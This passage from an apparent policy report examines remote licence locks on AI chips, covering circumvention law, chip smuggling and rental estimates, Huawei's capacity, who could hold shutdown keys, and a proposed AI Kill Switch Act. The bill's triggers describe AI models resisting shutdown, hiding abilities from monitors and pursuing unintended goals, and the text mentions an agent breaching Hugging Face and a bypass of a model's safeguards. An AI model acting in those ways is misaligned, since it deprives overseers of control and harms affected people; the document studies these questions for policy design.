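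In August 2024, in *Green v. Department of Justice*, the same court rejected their broader claim that the law restricts so much speech that it is invalid on its face. A researcher can still argue that the law is unconstitutional in a particular case. Under the ruling, a company selling working tools to unlock chips probably couldn't rely on a free speech defense, but someone who published a paper on a lock's weaknesses would have a much stronger one.

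### Europe and Canada

European Union law treats software separately from films and music. Its software directive requires governments to act against people who sell a tool, or hold it for commercial purposes, if its sole intended purpose is to defeat the protection on a program. The directive doesn't require them to punish the owner who uses the tool. The stricter copyright directive of 2001 also covers the act of circumvention, but it applies to works other than programs.

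In *Nintendo v. PC Box* (2014), the EU's top court explained how to apply the stricter rules. Nintendo had locked its consoles against unlicensed games, and PC Box sold equipment that let them run other software. The court held that the law protects a lock only if it is proportionate, and only so far as it prevents copyright infringement. National judges must consider whether another lock would protect copyright equally well while interfering less with lawful uses, and how people actually use the equipment that gets around the lock. A licence lock on an AI chip would do badly on this test, since it blocks all computation and prevents hardly any infringement.

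A later ruling, in October 2024, weakened lock makers' position further. In Sony's case against the accessory maker Datel, the court held that changing the data a program uses while it runs doesn't infringe the program's copyright if nobody copies the code. European law would therefore be a weak basis for protecting a chip lock, especially one that served American export policy.

In November 2024, Canada changed its law to let people circumvent locks for two purposes. One act allows it for diagnosing, maintaining or repairing a product, and the other for making products work together. Repair campaigners welcomed both acts but complained that ordinary owners still couldn't buy the tools they needed. As in the United States, it would be hard to argue that a chip needed repair if it had stopped for lack of a licence.

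Some campaigners want Canada to go much further. After Donald Trump threatened the country with tariffs in early 2025, Cory Doctorow proposed that it retaliate by repealing its ban on circumvention, which it had adopted in 2012 under American pressure. Canadian firms could then sell unlocking tools for American products worldwide. Repeal would breach the North American trade agreement, which requires each member to have such a ban, but Doctorow argued that Canada had little reason to keep a bargain that the United States had broken. Relying on copyright law to protect chip locks abroad could therefore be risky, because other countries adopted these rules partly in return for access to American markets and might repeal them if that access were threatened.

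### Why export law fits better

Export-control law doesn't depend on a copyrighted work. American rules forbid anyone to buy, use or service a controlled item if they know that someone exported it illegally, so an engineer who knowingly unlocked a smuggled chip would be breaking them whatever kind of lock it had. The penalties are also heavier:

| | Section 1201 | American export-control law |
|---|---|---|
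| Longest prison term for a first offence | 5 years | 20 years |
| Largest criminal fine for a first offence | $500,000 | $1 million per violation |
| Civil penalty | $200 to $2,500 per act or device, or losses and profits | More than $370,000 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is greater |
| Who can bring a civil case | Anyone injured | The government |
| Does it cover a lawful American owner who unlocks a chip at home? | Perhaps | Generally not |

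If the 10,000 diverted chips cost $30,000 each and were sold in one $300 million transaction, the civil penalty could reach $600 million, 24 times the maximum fixed copyright damages.

Export law wouldn't help enforce a general pause on AI training. If an American company bought its chips lawfully, kept them in the United States, and removed the lock to continue training during a pause, it would have exported nothing, so prosecutors would need section 1201 or a new law. Copyright law therefore matters more to those who want a pause than to those who only want to stop smuggling.

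Neither law has much force against a user whose government won't enforce it. American officials can claim that their export rules follow a chip to Shenzhen, but they can't search buildings or arrest anyone there without Chinese help. China has its own ban on circumvention, but its prosecutors seem very unlikely to use it to protect a lock meant to deny China computing power. A government can also withdraw protection openly. In March 2022, after Western countries imposed sanctions, Russia cut to zero the compensation it would pay patent owners from "unfriendly" states when it authorised others to use their inventions.

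The prosecution of Team Xecuter, a group that sold devices for unlocking the Nintendo Switch, shows how much enforcement depends on where the defendants are. The United States charged three men in 2020. Gary Bowser, a Canadian arrested in the Dominican Republic, pleaded guilty, and in February 2022 a judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison. By then neither of the others, a Frenchman and a Chinese national, had stood trial in the United States. The United States can still punish people like them when they travel, and can threaten any bank or supplier that needs American business. These measures work better against a trading company in Singapore than against a Chinese state laboratory.

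### Whom the law has deterred

There is little sign that section 1201 has deterred ordinary users. The jailbreaking exemption covered phones from 2010 and tablets only from 2015, but in the intervening years iPad owners used the same jailbreaks as iPhone owners. Companies rarely sue individual owners, who are numerous, hard to identify and often customers. The operator of a large cluster of AI chips would be easier to find and worth suing, so the law may deter data centres in the United States more than it has deterred phone owners.

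Anti-circumvention law has had more effect on people who supply tools. Besides Bowser, it reached the developers of Yuzu, a program that let people play Switch games on a computer. In March 2024, a week after Nintendo sued, they agreed to pay $2.4 million and shut the project down. *Sony v. Hotz* also ended with a ban on Hotz's work, but other people already had his method. The law can make it costly to openly run a business in unlocking tools, but it can't recall a tool that has already spread. Companies don't always use the law, either. Nvidia isn't known to have sued NiceHash, which openly advertised that it had defeated the mining limiter.

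The evidence about researchers is more disputed. In 2001 the computer scientist Edward Felten and colleagues withdrew a paper on weaknesses in music protection after the recording industry warned them of legal action, then presented it four months later. Manufacturers in Europe make such threats too, under other laws, as when Newag sued the engineers who examined its trains.

In October 2024 the Copyright Office refused researchers an exemption to test whether AI models produced biased or otherwise harmful output. The Register of Copyrights found no specific case of research that section 1201 had stopped, and thought that most of the planned work, such as writing prompts to get around a model's safeguards, wasn't circumvention. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said such work "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security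 Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, which advises the Register, disagreed and gave weight to academics who described a "chilling effect".

Demanding named examples will miss some of the harm, because research that nobody starts leaves few traces. But the researchers could have described projects they had dropped, and the Register found none in their evidence. The AI dispute is a poor guide to chips, because testing a chip lock would involve real attempts to defeat it.

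An exemption for good-faith security research covers some of that testing. The researchers must work on a lawfully acquired device, or have its owner's permission, and use what they learn mainly to improve security. The Register intends to renew it until 2030. A university that bought locked chips could probably test them and publish its findings, but three problems would remain:

- The exemption doesn't cover distributing tools, so a team that shared working code for others to check its results would need one of the narrower permanent exceptions.
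- A smuggled chip is unlikely to count as lawfully acquired, although diverted chips would show best how the locks fail in practice.
- The exemption gives no protection under other laws, such as those on computer crime, and a chipmaker could threaten a lawsuit that a small laboratory couldn't afford to win.

Researchers working under a government contract would avoid most of the copyright problem, because the statute already exempts contractors doing authorised security work. But the government might decide what they could publish. Buyers in Malaysia or France would have more reason to believe independent researchers than a laboratory working for the key holder. A law that deterred independent researchers wouldn't stop a foreign intelligence service from finding the same flaws.

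### What would settle the question

The Supreme Court could choose between *Chamberlain* and *MDY*, but even the *MDY* reading would not protect a lock in silicon with no program behind it, and it probably would not protect a lock that left the firmware readable. A ruling that the right to run a device counts as "access" to its software would cover most firmware locks. It would also strengthen the locks on tractors, printers and phones, which is a large side effect for a policy about AI chips.

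Congress could settle the matter more directly by banning tampering with chip controls in the law that required them. The Clean Air Act does something similar for cars. It forbids people to disable emission controls or sell parts that defeat them, whether or not the controls contain copyrighted software. The copyright exemption for vehicle repair is expressly no defence under environmental rules.

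A separate law would also take decisions about exemptions away from the Copyright Office, which generally considers only copyright and wouldn't weigh the danger of an unlicensed training run. Foster's planned licensing bill would be an obvious place for it. The bill could require the key holder's permission to bypass a lock, rather than the copyright owner's, and could protect researchers who test a lock and report its flaws, as well as the tools they share for that purpose.

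## Ways round a chip control that leave the chip untouched

Chinese companies have obtained large amounts of American computing power without breaking any lock, because AI chips don't yet have one. At the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Tim Scott listed their methods as chip smuggling, third-country intermediaries and "remote access workarounds" (Hendrix). A lock would stop some of the smuggling, but by itself it would do little about rented chips or chips sold before it existed, and nothing about chips that China makes.

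| Route | What a location check would do | What a licence lock would do |
|---|---|---|
| Diverting new chips through a third country | Expose the loss, while the chips keep working | Stop the chips, once the key holder knows to refuse renewal |
| Renting chips in a third country | Nothing, because the chips are where they should be | Stop them only if the key holder knows who the customer is |
| Using chips made before the control | Cover those with a built-in key, through new software | Cover only those whose owners install new firmware |
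| Buying Chinese chips | Nothing | Nothing |

### Diversion through third countries

In March 2026, in the largest prosecution for diversion so far, the US Justice Department charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI hardware, notes that the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of those servers in China, all from April and May 2025. But the indictment also alleges that most of the front company's orders went there, and that the company had nowhere to store or use so many machines. If so, a surprise visit could have exposed the scheme without any special hardware.

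The other large case, still under investigation, involves Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Jensen Huang told the Senate that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after inspections at which "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes". He also said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", but said he believed Megaspeed had not diverted any (Mollman). The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal inquiry, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

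Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 "H100-equivalents" to China by the end of 2025, each being the computing power of one Nvidia H100. That would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and combines two methods:

- Adding up the chips in known cases, then adjusting for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody noticed, gives about 530,000.
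- Multiplying the number of sellers in China's grey market by how much each one sells, then allowing for chips that bypass those sellers, gives about 700,000.

The agreement between the two estimates adds only limited confidence, because each range spans roughly a factor of ten and both estimates depend on press reports, some of which may describe the same chips. The biggest unknown in the first method is the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI's central guess is a quarter, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

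Earlier estimates were just as uncertain. The figure of 140,000 chips that campaigners cite for 2024 comes from CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), which gave a range of 20,000 to 800,000.

The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for nearly 90% of the computing power in the known cases. Both involve established companies and repeated large orders, which location checks suit best. If Megaspeed's chips had been set up to answer a weekly ping, Nvidia would have had a list of the chips that didn't respond and wouldn't have needed to argue over boxes. A key holder could also have used that list to refuse to renew the missing chips' licences.

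Informants may be a cheaper source of leads. *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, describes a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected in export cases. The Senate passed the bill in May 2026. The largest civil fine for a $510 million sale would be about $1 billion, so an employee who reported such a sale could earn at least $100 million if the government collected the full fine.

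### Renting chips in another country

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent American chips in countries such as Malaysia without breaking the law, so most of those that did were not evading export controls. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, explains that the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), decided in 2009 that providing computing capacity was not an export and reaffirmed that view in 2014.

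Nobody knows how much US compute China rents through the cloud. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, with the low end more likely. Analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated about 1 million. A forecast made before the rules changed, reported in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), put the total at 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

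These figures give a rough idea of how much a perfect lock on smuggled chips would have achieved. Epoch AI's numbers imply that China had got about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by legal import or domestic production by the end of 2025. Adding 660,000 smuggled and 670,000 rented, the smuggled share of everything Chinese companies could use was

0.66 ÷ (1.2 + 0.66 + 0.67) = 26%

or anywhere from 13% to 46% across Epoch AI's range for smuggling. The lock would have removed about a quarter of their computing power, and less if they had responded by renting more, which was then both legal and easy.

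The Commerce Department's new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know the data centre receiving them will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers chips already abroad if a data centre starts using them for such customers. It separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

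"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 15,800 units, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

added up across data centres that operate as one. The low estimate of Chinese rental is almost 900 times that amount. The rule should therefore catch any rental big enough to train a leading model, provided the operator knows who the customer is and tells the truth about it.

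Data centres that already serve these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Commerce can refuse to let them have new chips, but it can't stop them using the chips they already have. A licence lock would let it do that. This is a stronger argument for a lock than anything in the smuggling cases, because a location check is useless here.

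A lock would work only if Commerce were willing to use it. President Trump suggested in November that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. An official worried about such a dispute could also keep renewing a chip's licence.

### Chips made before the lock

A lock built only into new chips would leave a large stock of existing chips without one. Epoch AI counted more than 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). That would fill about 13 data centres the size of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest.

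The stock matters less each year as a share of the total, because sales are growing so fast. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has doubled about every nine months since 2024. There are 12/9 doublings in a year, so sales grow by a factor of

2<sup>12/9</sup> = 2.52

each year. If sales had always grown at that rate, the total ever sold would grow at the same rate, and the total *T* years ago would be 2.52<sup>−*T*</sup> of today's. Everything else is newer, so the share sold in the last *T* years is

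1 − 2.52<sup>−*T*</sup>

If every new chip had a lock from a certain date, this would also be the locked share *T* years later.

| Years since the lock began | Share with the lock | Total computing power (start = 1) | Computing power without the lock (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 60% | 2.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 84% | 6.4 | 1 |
| 4 | 98% | 40 | 1 |

The calculation assumes that growth stays constant, that every maker in every country adds the lock on the same day, and that old chips never break or go out of use. The growth rate affects the result most. If sales doubled every 18 months, the locked share would be only 37% after one year and 60% after two. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown, though they aren't statistically significant. But sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023, so there are somewhat fewer old chips than the formula assumes. The assumption about makers is the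 least realistic, because Huawei has no reason to install an American lock.

The last column matters most for safety. If a dangerous AI system needed the largest computers of its day, the unlocked chips would soon be too small a share to matter. But if it needed only a fixed amount of computing power, the same chips would still be enough four years later, and better algorithms might have reduced the amount needed. A lock would also make unlocked chips more valuable, so owners would probably keep them running longer.

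At this rate of growth, each year spent developing the lock multiplies the stock of chips without it by about 2.5. Petrie's firmware lock could reduce that stock, but only if owners installed it.

### What China can make for itself

Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips it probably contained. This gave about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% range 36,000 to 141,000), or about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, when another building should open.

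One site is a poor measure of a country's supply, but sales figures support a similar conclusion. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026. Each has about 0.76 of an H100's performance, so the total is about 690,000 H100-equivalents, close to the central estimate of what smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025.

Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Software is another obstacle. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI described the programming tools for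 Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and predicted that Chinese developers would keep preferring Western chips for training when they could get them.

Some Chinese developers are moving to Chinese chips. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling much of the live traffic for one of its models. It reportedly plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia (Hart 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). Running a finished model is easier than training one, so this doesn't show that DeepSeek could do without Nvidia. But Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips are beginning to be used for training too.

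### Would a lock speed up the change?

Opponents of a lock expect it to drive buyers to Huawei, because a weaker chip that nobody can switch off may be a better investment than a stronger one that Washington can disable. Supporters can reply that export controls have already had that effect. Hart writes that Chinese buyers now avoid American chips even where licences exist. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects Beijing to use procurement rules to sustain demand for domestic chips whatever the United States does.

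For China, the supporters' reply is more convincing. Beijing was already steering companies away from Nvidia when no chip had a lock, and a lock could hardly increase Huawei's sales while Huawei can't make enough chips to meet existing demand.

Buyers in Malaysia, Brazil and the Gulf states have mostly been able to choose American chips. For now they would have trouble replacing them with Huawei's, since China needs nearly everything Huawei makes. If Huawei's production eventually exceeds Chinese demand, American firms could lose sales because of a lock, in addition to those already lost to export controls. Such a surplus seems unlikely before 2028, given the shortage of memory.

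While Huawei sells all it can make, its prices and waiting lists would be better evidence than its sales figures of whether the lock or export controls are driving foreign buyers to its chips. If foreign buyers began offering more for the same Ascend chip soon after Congress passed a licensing law, with no change in export limits, the lock would be the most likely cause. If offers rose when Washington tightened export limits and barely moved when it announced a lock, the export controls would be the most likely cause.

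The events of November 2026 are a poor early test of how buyers react to chip controls, because the US government and Nvidia acted too close together. Malaysian cloud companies came under the new licence requirement on 19 November, and Nvidia announced compulsory tracking for them eleven days later, so either could explain a fall in their orders. Similar companies in countries such as Japan face the tracking but not the new licence requirement. If their orders to Nvidia held up while Malaysian orders fell, that would suggest that buyers object more to waiting for an export licence than to being tracked. Only an actual lock, or a law requiring one, would show how buyers feel about chips that can be switched off.

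## Who may order a shutdown, and which design choices win acceptance

Buyers might object less to a chip that someone else can shut down if they trusted whoever held that power. No AI chip has a licence lock yet, so nobody knows whom buyers would trust. The closest evidence is research on why people obey the law and a June 2026 case in which the US government ordered an AI company to cut off foreign users of its best models.

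### Why people obey, and whether companies and states do the same

In spring 1984 the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed a random sample of 1,575 Chicago residents, and he re-interviewed 804 of them a year later. He compared how often they broke everyday laws with how likely they thought punishment was and how far they felt obliged to obey. Tyler (2006) concludes in *Why people obey the law* that they complied mainly because they respected legitimate authority, not because they feared punishment. People who had dealt with the police or courts also cared whether the procedure was fair, even when the result went against them.

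Tyler found that people's own morality also affected whether they obeyed the law. In *Obeying the Law in America* he lists copying software among the offences that some Americans don't consider wrong. A company that sees nothing wrong with running a chip it has paid for would likewise have one less reason to comply with a lock on it.

The Chicago survey relied on self-reported behaviour, but later research broadly supports its findings. *Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law*, a meta-analysis of 64 studies, found that belief in an authority's legitimacy predicted compliance, including in studies that followed the same people over time. In those studies, fair treatment predicted legitimacy but had no reliable separate effect on compliance. An appeal procedure that chip owners regarded as a sham would therefore do little to make them comply with the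 key holder.

Most of this research concerns individuals and their own country's authorities. Chan, Bradford and Stott, in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of procedural justice and legitimacy in policing*, pooled 123 studies covering 200,966 people and found that legitimacy was also linked to social identity, meaning a sense of belonging to the same group as the authority. A Malaysian company has little reason to feel part of the public the US Commerce Department serves, so a fair hearing from the department would probably count for less with that company than with one in Texas. Companies also weigh penalties against profits more deliberately than drivers do when deciding whether to speed.

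The June 2026 order shows how one company and several governments reacted to a real shutdown, though of AI models rather than chips. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Fable and Mythos models, including foreign employees in the United States (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)). To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026)).

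In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe AI models through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but objected to how the government had used this power. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, officials had published neither the order nor their reasons, and some observers suspected them of singling out the company.

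European politicians quoted in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) objected to relying on technology that others could switch off. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that others can unplug any infrastructure they control. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe couldn't keep building on technology that a foreign government could switch off overnight. None of those quoted asked Washington for a fairer procedure, and several wanted Europe to build its own models.

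Anthropic's compliance is weak evidence of legitimacy, because defying an export order carries heavy penalties. The complaints are more informative, and suggest that fair procedure matters most to companies already subject to the key holder's laws, and that foreign governments want either a say in the decision or machines that don't depend on it.

### Rules that nobody can break

Some legal scholars distrust enforcement by design no matter who controls it. In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), Lawrence Lessig argued that software regulates people much as law does, and that governments can hide a policy in it and escape blame. Jonathan Zittrain worried about "perfect enforcement", which would stop people from protesting a law by breaking it and stop officials from overlooking cases where applying it would be foolish. Roger Brownsword, who calls such controls "technological management",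 objected on moral grounds that people can't choose to do right if technology has removed the alternative.

The argument that locks should leave room for protest is the weakest one for AI chips. Civil disobedience by a company with 10,000 chips has less moral appeal than a citizen's refusal to obey an unjust law, and few people would want to preserve anyone's freedom to train a system that can make bioweapons. Most device locks have been breakable. A lock that only the most skilled owners could break might be worse than an unbreakable one, because it would restrict honest companies while smugglers ran their chips freely.

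A licence lock would give all the discretion to the key holder, who decides whether to sign each licence. Under an ordinary order, the company that receives it has some discretion too, because it can delay or refuse while a court considers the matter. EchoStar, for example, didn't disable its customers' video recorders while its appeal was pending. If those recorders had needed a weekly licence from the court, they would have stopped working before the appeal was over.

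The critics' best argument against a chip lock is that owners lose the chance to appeal a shutdown. It is also the easiest to answer, because a law could require the key holder to keep authorizing the chip until an independent party had heard the owner's case.

### Who could hold the key

| Key holder | Main attraction | Main reason for distrust |
|---|---|---|
| The chipmaker | Already signs firmware and knows its customers | Could use the lock for its own profit |
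| One government | Answers to voters and courts at home | Foreign owners have no vote |
| A treaty body | Its members share control | Could be slow, and no existing body has such a power |
| Several governments signing together | No single member can stop the chips | A group of members still can |

A chipmaker would be the quickest choice. O'Gara and colleagues point out that companies could benefit from such controls by enforcing their own terms of service. Some customers have bought Nvidia's cheaper gaming cards in bulk for AI training, which its terms forbid, and a lock could force them to buy data-centre chips instead. That possibility would give buyers good reason to doubt that the lock was there for safety.

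O'Gara and colleagues prefer that governments set the rules, because governments face less commercial pressure. They imagine rules "agreed by democratic nations". Chip owners in those countries could vote for or against the officials involved. China and the Gulf monarchies would have to follow rules they had no part in making. After June 2026, America's allies might also not trust Washington to hold the key alone.

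A treaty body would share that control. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and reports violations but can't switch off a reactor. Ansari uses the IAEA as a model for detecting tampering rather than making it impossible. A body that could stop a member's data centres would need far more trust than the IAEA has ever had.

An international agreement on AI might not need the power to shut down chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that access for inspectors can often replace features that chips don't yet have. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to check that they stayed there. States would find this intrusive, but they would keep control of their own machines. Inspections alone can't stop a state that decides to break the agreement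 openly, whereas a licence lock could if the state's engineers were unable to bypass it.

### Three signatures out of five

Suppose five governments each hold one key, and the chips run only under a licence signed by at least three of them. Any three governments can then keep the chips running by signing, or stop them by refusing to sign, while one or two can do neither.

The rule also protects against accidents. If each government had a 1% chance of being unable to sign at a given moment, and the failures were independent, the chance of at least three failing together would be about

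10 × 0.01<sup>3</sup> × 0.99<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 100 for a single key holder. The 10 is the number of ways to choose three governments from five. A war or a shared software fault could disable several at once, so the real risk would be higher.

The opposite rule would let chips run by default and require three signatures to stop them. The two rules give the same result when all five governments take a side, but can differ when some abstain.

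| Governments that want the chips to run | Governments that want them to stop | Silent | Running needs three signatures | Stopping needs three signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | Run | Run |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | Stop | Stop |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Stop | Run |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | Stop | Run |

Lawful owners would much prefer the second rule, because a deadlock or a broken computer wouldn't stop their chips. But under this rule, a smuggler can block a stop order by keeping the chip offline.

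A compromise would keep the expiring licences but have each government's computer sign renewals automatically, unless three governments had voted to stop a particular chip. Smuggled chips would still run out of licences, but government inaction would no longer stop other chips. The arrangement would depend on governments keeping their promise to leave the computers running, because three of them could still block renewals by switching theirs off.

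Who holds the keys may matter more than how many signatures are required. If any three of five keyholders could run or stop every chip, and the five were the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, China and Brazil, the first three could act without consulting the other two. China's key would not protect it from a coalition it has good reason to expect.

The membership arrangement would also have to last through changes of government and alliance for as long as the chips lasted. Members could change even though Petrie's public keys are permanent, because cryptographers can divide one private key into shares and later issue new shares to new members. But three former members who had secretly kept their old shares could still sign together.

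### A shutdown law for AI models

No country has a law for stopping AI chips remotely, but a bill before Congress sets out who could order an AI model stopped, and how. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It covers models that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offering them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

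The Secretary of Homeland Security could act after one of four kinds of incident outside testing:

- The model, or someone else, interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The model does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- The model hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

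Unlike the second trigger, which sets a clear minimum for harm, the fourth sets none and could cover a fairly ordinary malfunction. The bill instead limits the response, which must be "proportionate" to the incident. After consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence, the secretary could order anything from suspending one user's account to a full shutdown. The company would have to warn its users as far as practicable, and the secretary would have to report to Congress.

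Under the bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider a shutdown order, but the order would stay in force. If the secretary didn't reply within five days, the request would count as denied. The company could also appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Its customers would have neither right, and nobody would receive compensation for a mistaken shutdown.

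Defying an order could bring a fine of $20 million a day. The smallest company covered would earn $500 million a year from the model, or $1.4 million a day, so the fine would be about 15 times its daily revenue. A company earning $50 billion a year, or $137 million a day, could pay the fine and keep 85% of its revenue. DW observes that the law would still rely on companies' cooperation. Because a chip lock would work without that cooperation, it would make orders easier to enforce, but the procedure for using it would also need to be fairer.

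The sponsors say the bill responds to the June order, for which they think officials had to make awkward use of export law, and to a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by an agent built on OpenAI's models. The bill might not have applied in either case. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began during an internal test of an unreleased model, and the bill excludes tests. The June order followed a reported way around Fable's safeguards, but Anthropic said it knew of no harm that had resulted.

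In a poll cited by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 86% of voters wanted AI companies to have a guaranteed ability to shut their systems down. The idea is popular with voters, but the poll is little evidence of whether the companies that the secretary could shut down would accept it. In late November the bill was still in committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

### Design choices that could make a lock more acceptable

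A chip law could borrow some of these rules and add others. Nine design choices come up most often in disputes over locked devices and AI chips. Each addresses a real objection, but the evidence that it would persuade owners is uneven.

| Choice | Objection it answers | Cost to enforcement | Evidence that it would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Hidden control | Almost none | Moderate |
| Open design and outside testing | Secret back doors | Low | Moderate |
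| A narrow purpose fixed in hardware | New uses later | High for a general pause | Moderate |
| Notice and appeal | Arbitrary decisions | About a week's delay | Fairly strong, but mostly about individuals |
| Compensation | Losses from mistakes | Money, and perhaps timid officials | Weak |
| Slowing instead of stopping | Damage from a sudden halt | High against smugglers | Weak |
| Exempting safety-critical uses | Danger to life | Depends on preventing false claims | Weak |
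| Locking the key holder's own chips | One-sided power | Mostly political | Indirect |
| Expiry of the lock | Permanent control | Low for export rules | None from a comparable lock |

Disclosing the lock is the easiest design choice to recommend, because owners would discover it anyway. Polish railways and Colorado households were angry partly because the control surprised them. But disclosure isn't enough by itself, since Deere's customers knew about the repair locks and still sued.

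An open design would help to answer the suspicion that China raised about Nvidia's H20, and that critics once raised about Clipper's secret cipher. Ansari names OpenTitan and Caliptra as existing open designs for a root of trust. Buyers would also need to know that the chips matched the published design, and Petrie suggests taking apart a random sample. If one chip in a hundred were different, a sample of 300 would include at least one such chip with a probability of

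1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> = 95%

At $30,000 a chip, the test would destroy $9 million worth of hardware, which a government could afford. It would probably miss a handful of altered chips made for one customer.

A narrow purpose is harder to guarantee. Hardware can limit what a lock does, for instance by giving it no access to the owner's data, but not why the key holder refuses a licence. A chip stops in the same way whether the reason is smuggling, a trade dispute or a general pause. Advocates and buyers also disagree about whether the purpose should be narrow. O'Gara and colleagues value mechanisms that governments can adapt as risks change, and FlexHEG's designers want rules that can change without new hardware, but owners fear this flexibility. A law could list the permitted reasons for refusal, which would reassure American companies more than foreign ones.

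Notice and appeal have the strongest research support, and a licence lock leaves time for both. If the key holder announced that it would refuse to renew a licence with seven days left, the owner could have the two days to object that the shutdown bill allows, followed by the bill's five days for an answer. This would give a smuggler no extra time, because the licence would have lasted those seven days anyway. For the appeal to count as fair, someone other than the key holder should decide it, and the licence should continue if no answer comes. A court would need longer than a week, so it would also need the power to order temporary licences.

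Compensation would make officials more careful and owners less resentful. A 1% charge on a $30,000 chip would raise $300, enough to pay every owner for about six days of wrongful shutdown if a chip earns $48 a day. Only a few owners would need to claim. But past cases give little reason to think that money settles owners' complaints. Although refunds helped end the FTC's inquiry into Revolv, a refund didn't satisfy the student whose notes Amazon had made useless.

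Slowing chips down works better in a dispute with a lawful owner than against smuggling. At half speed, a hospital could keep its most urgent work going, and a 100-day training run would take 200 days. But 10,000 smuggled chips at half speed would still do the work of 5,000. RAND's proposed drop to 1% would avoid this problem only because it amounts to a stop. Even a partial slowdown can provoke circumvention, as when miners attacked an Nvidia limiter that halved the speed of some calculations.

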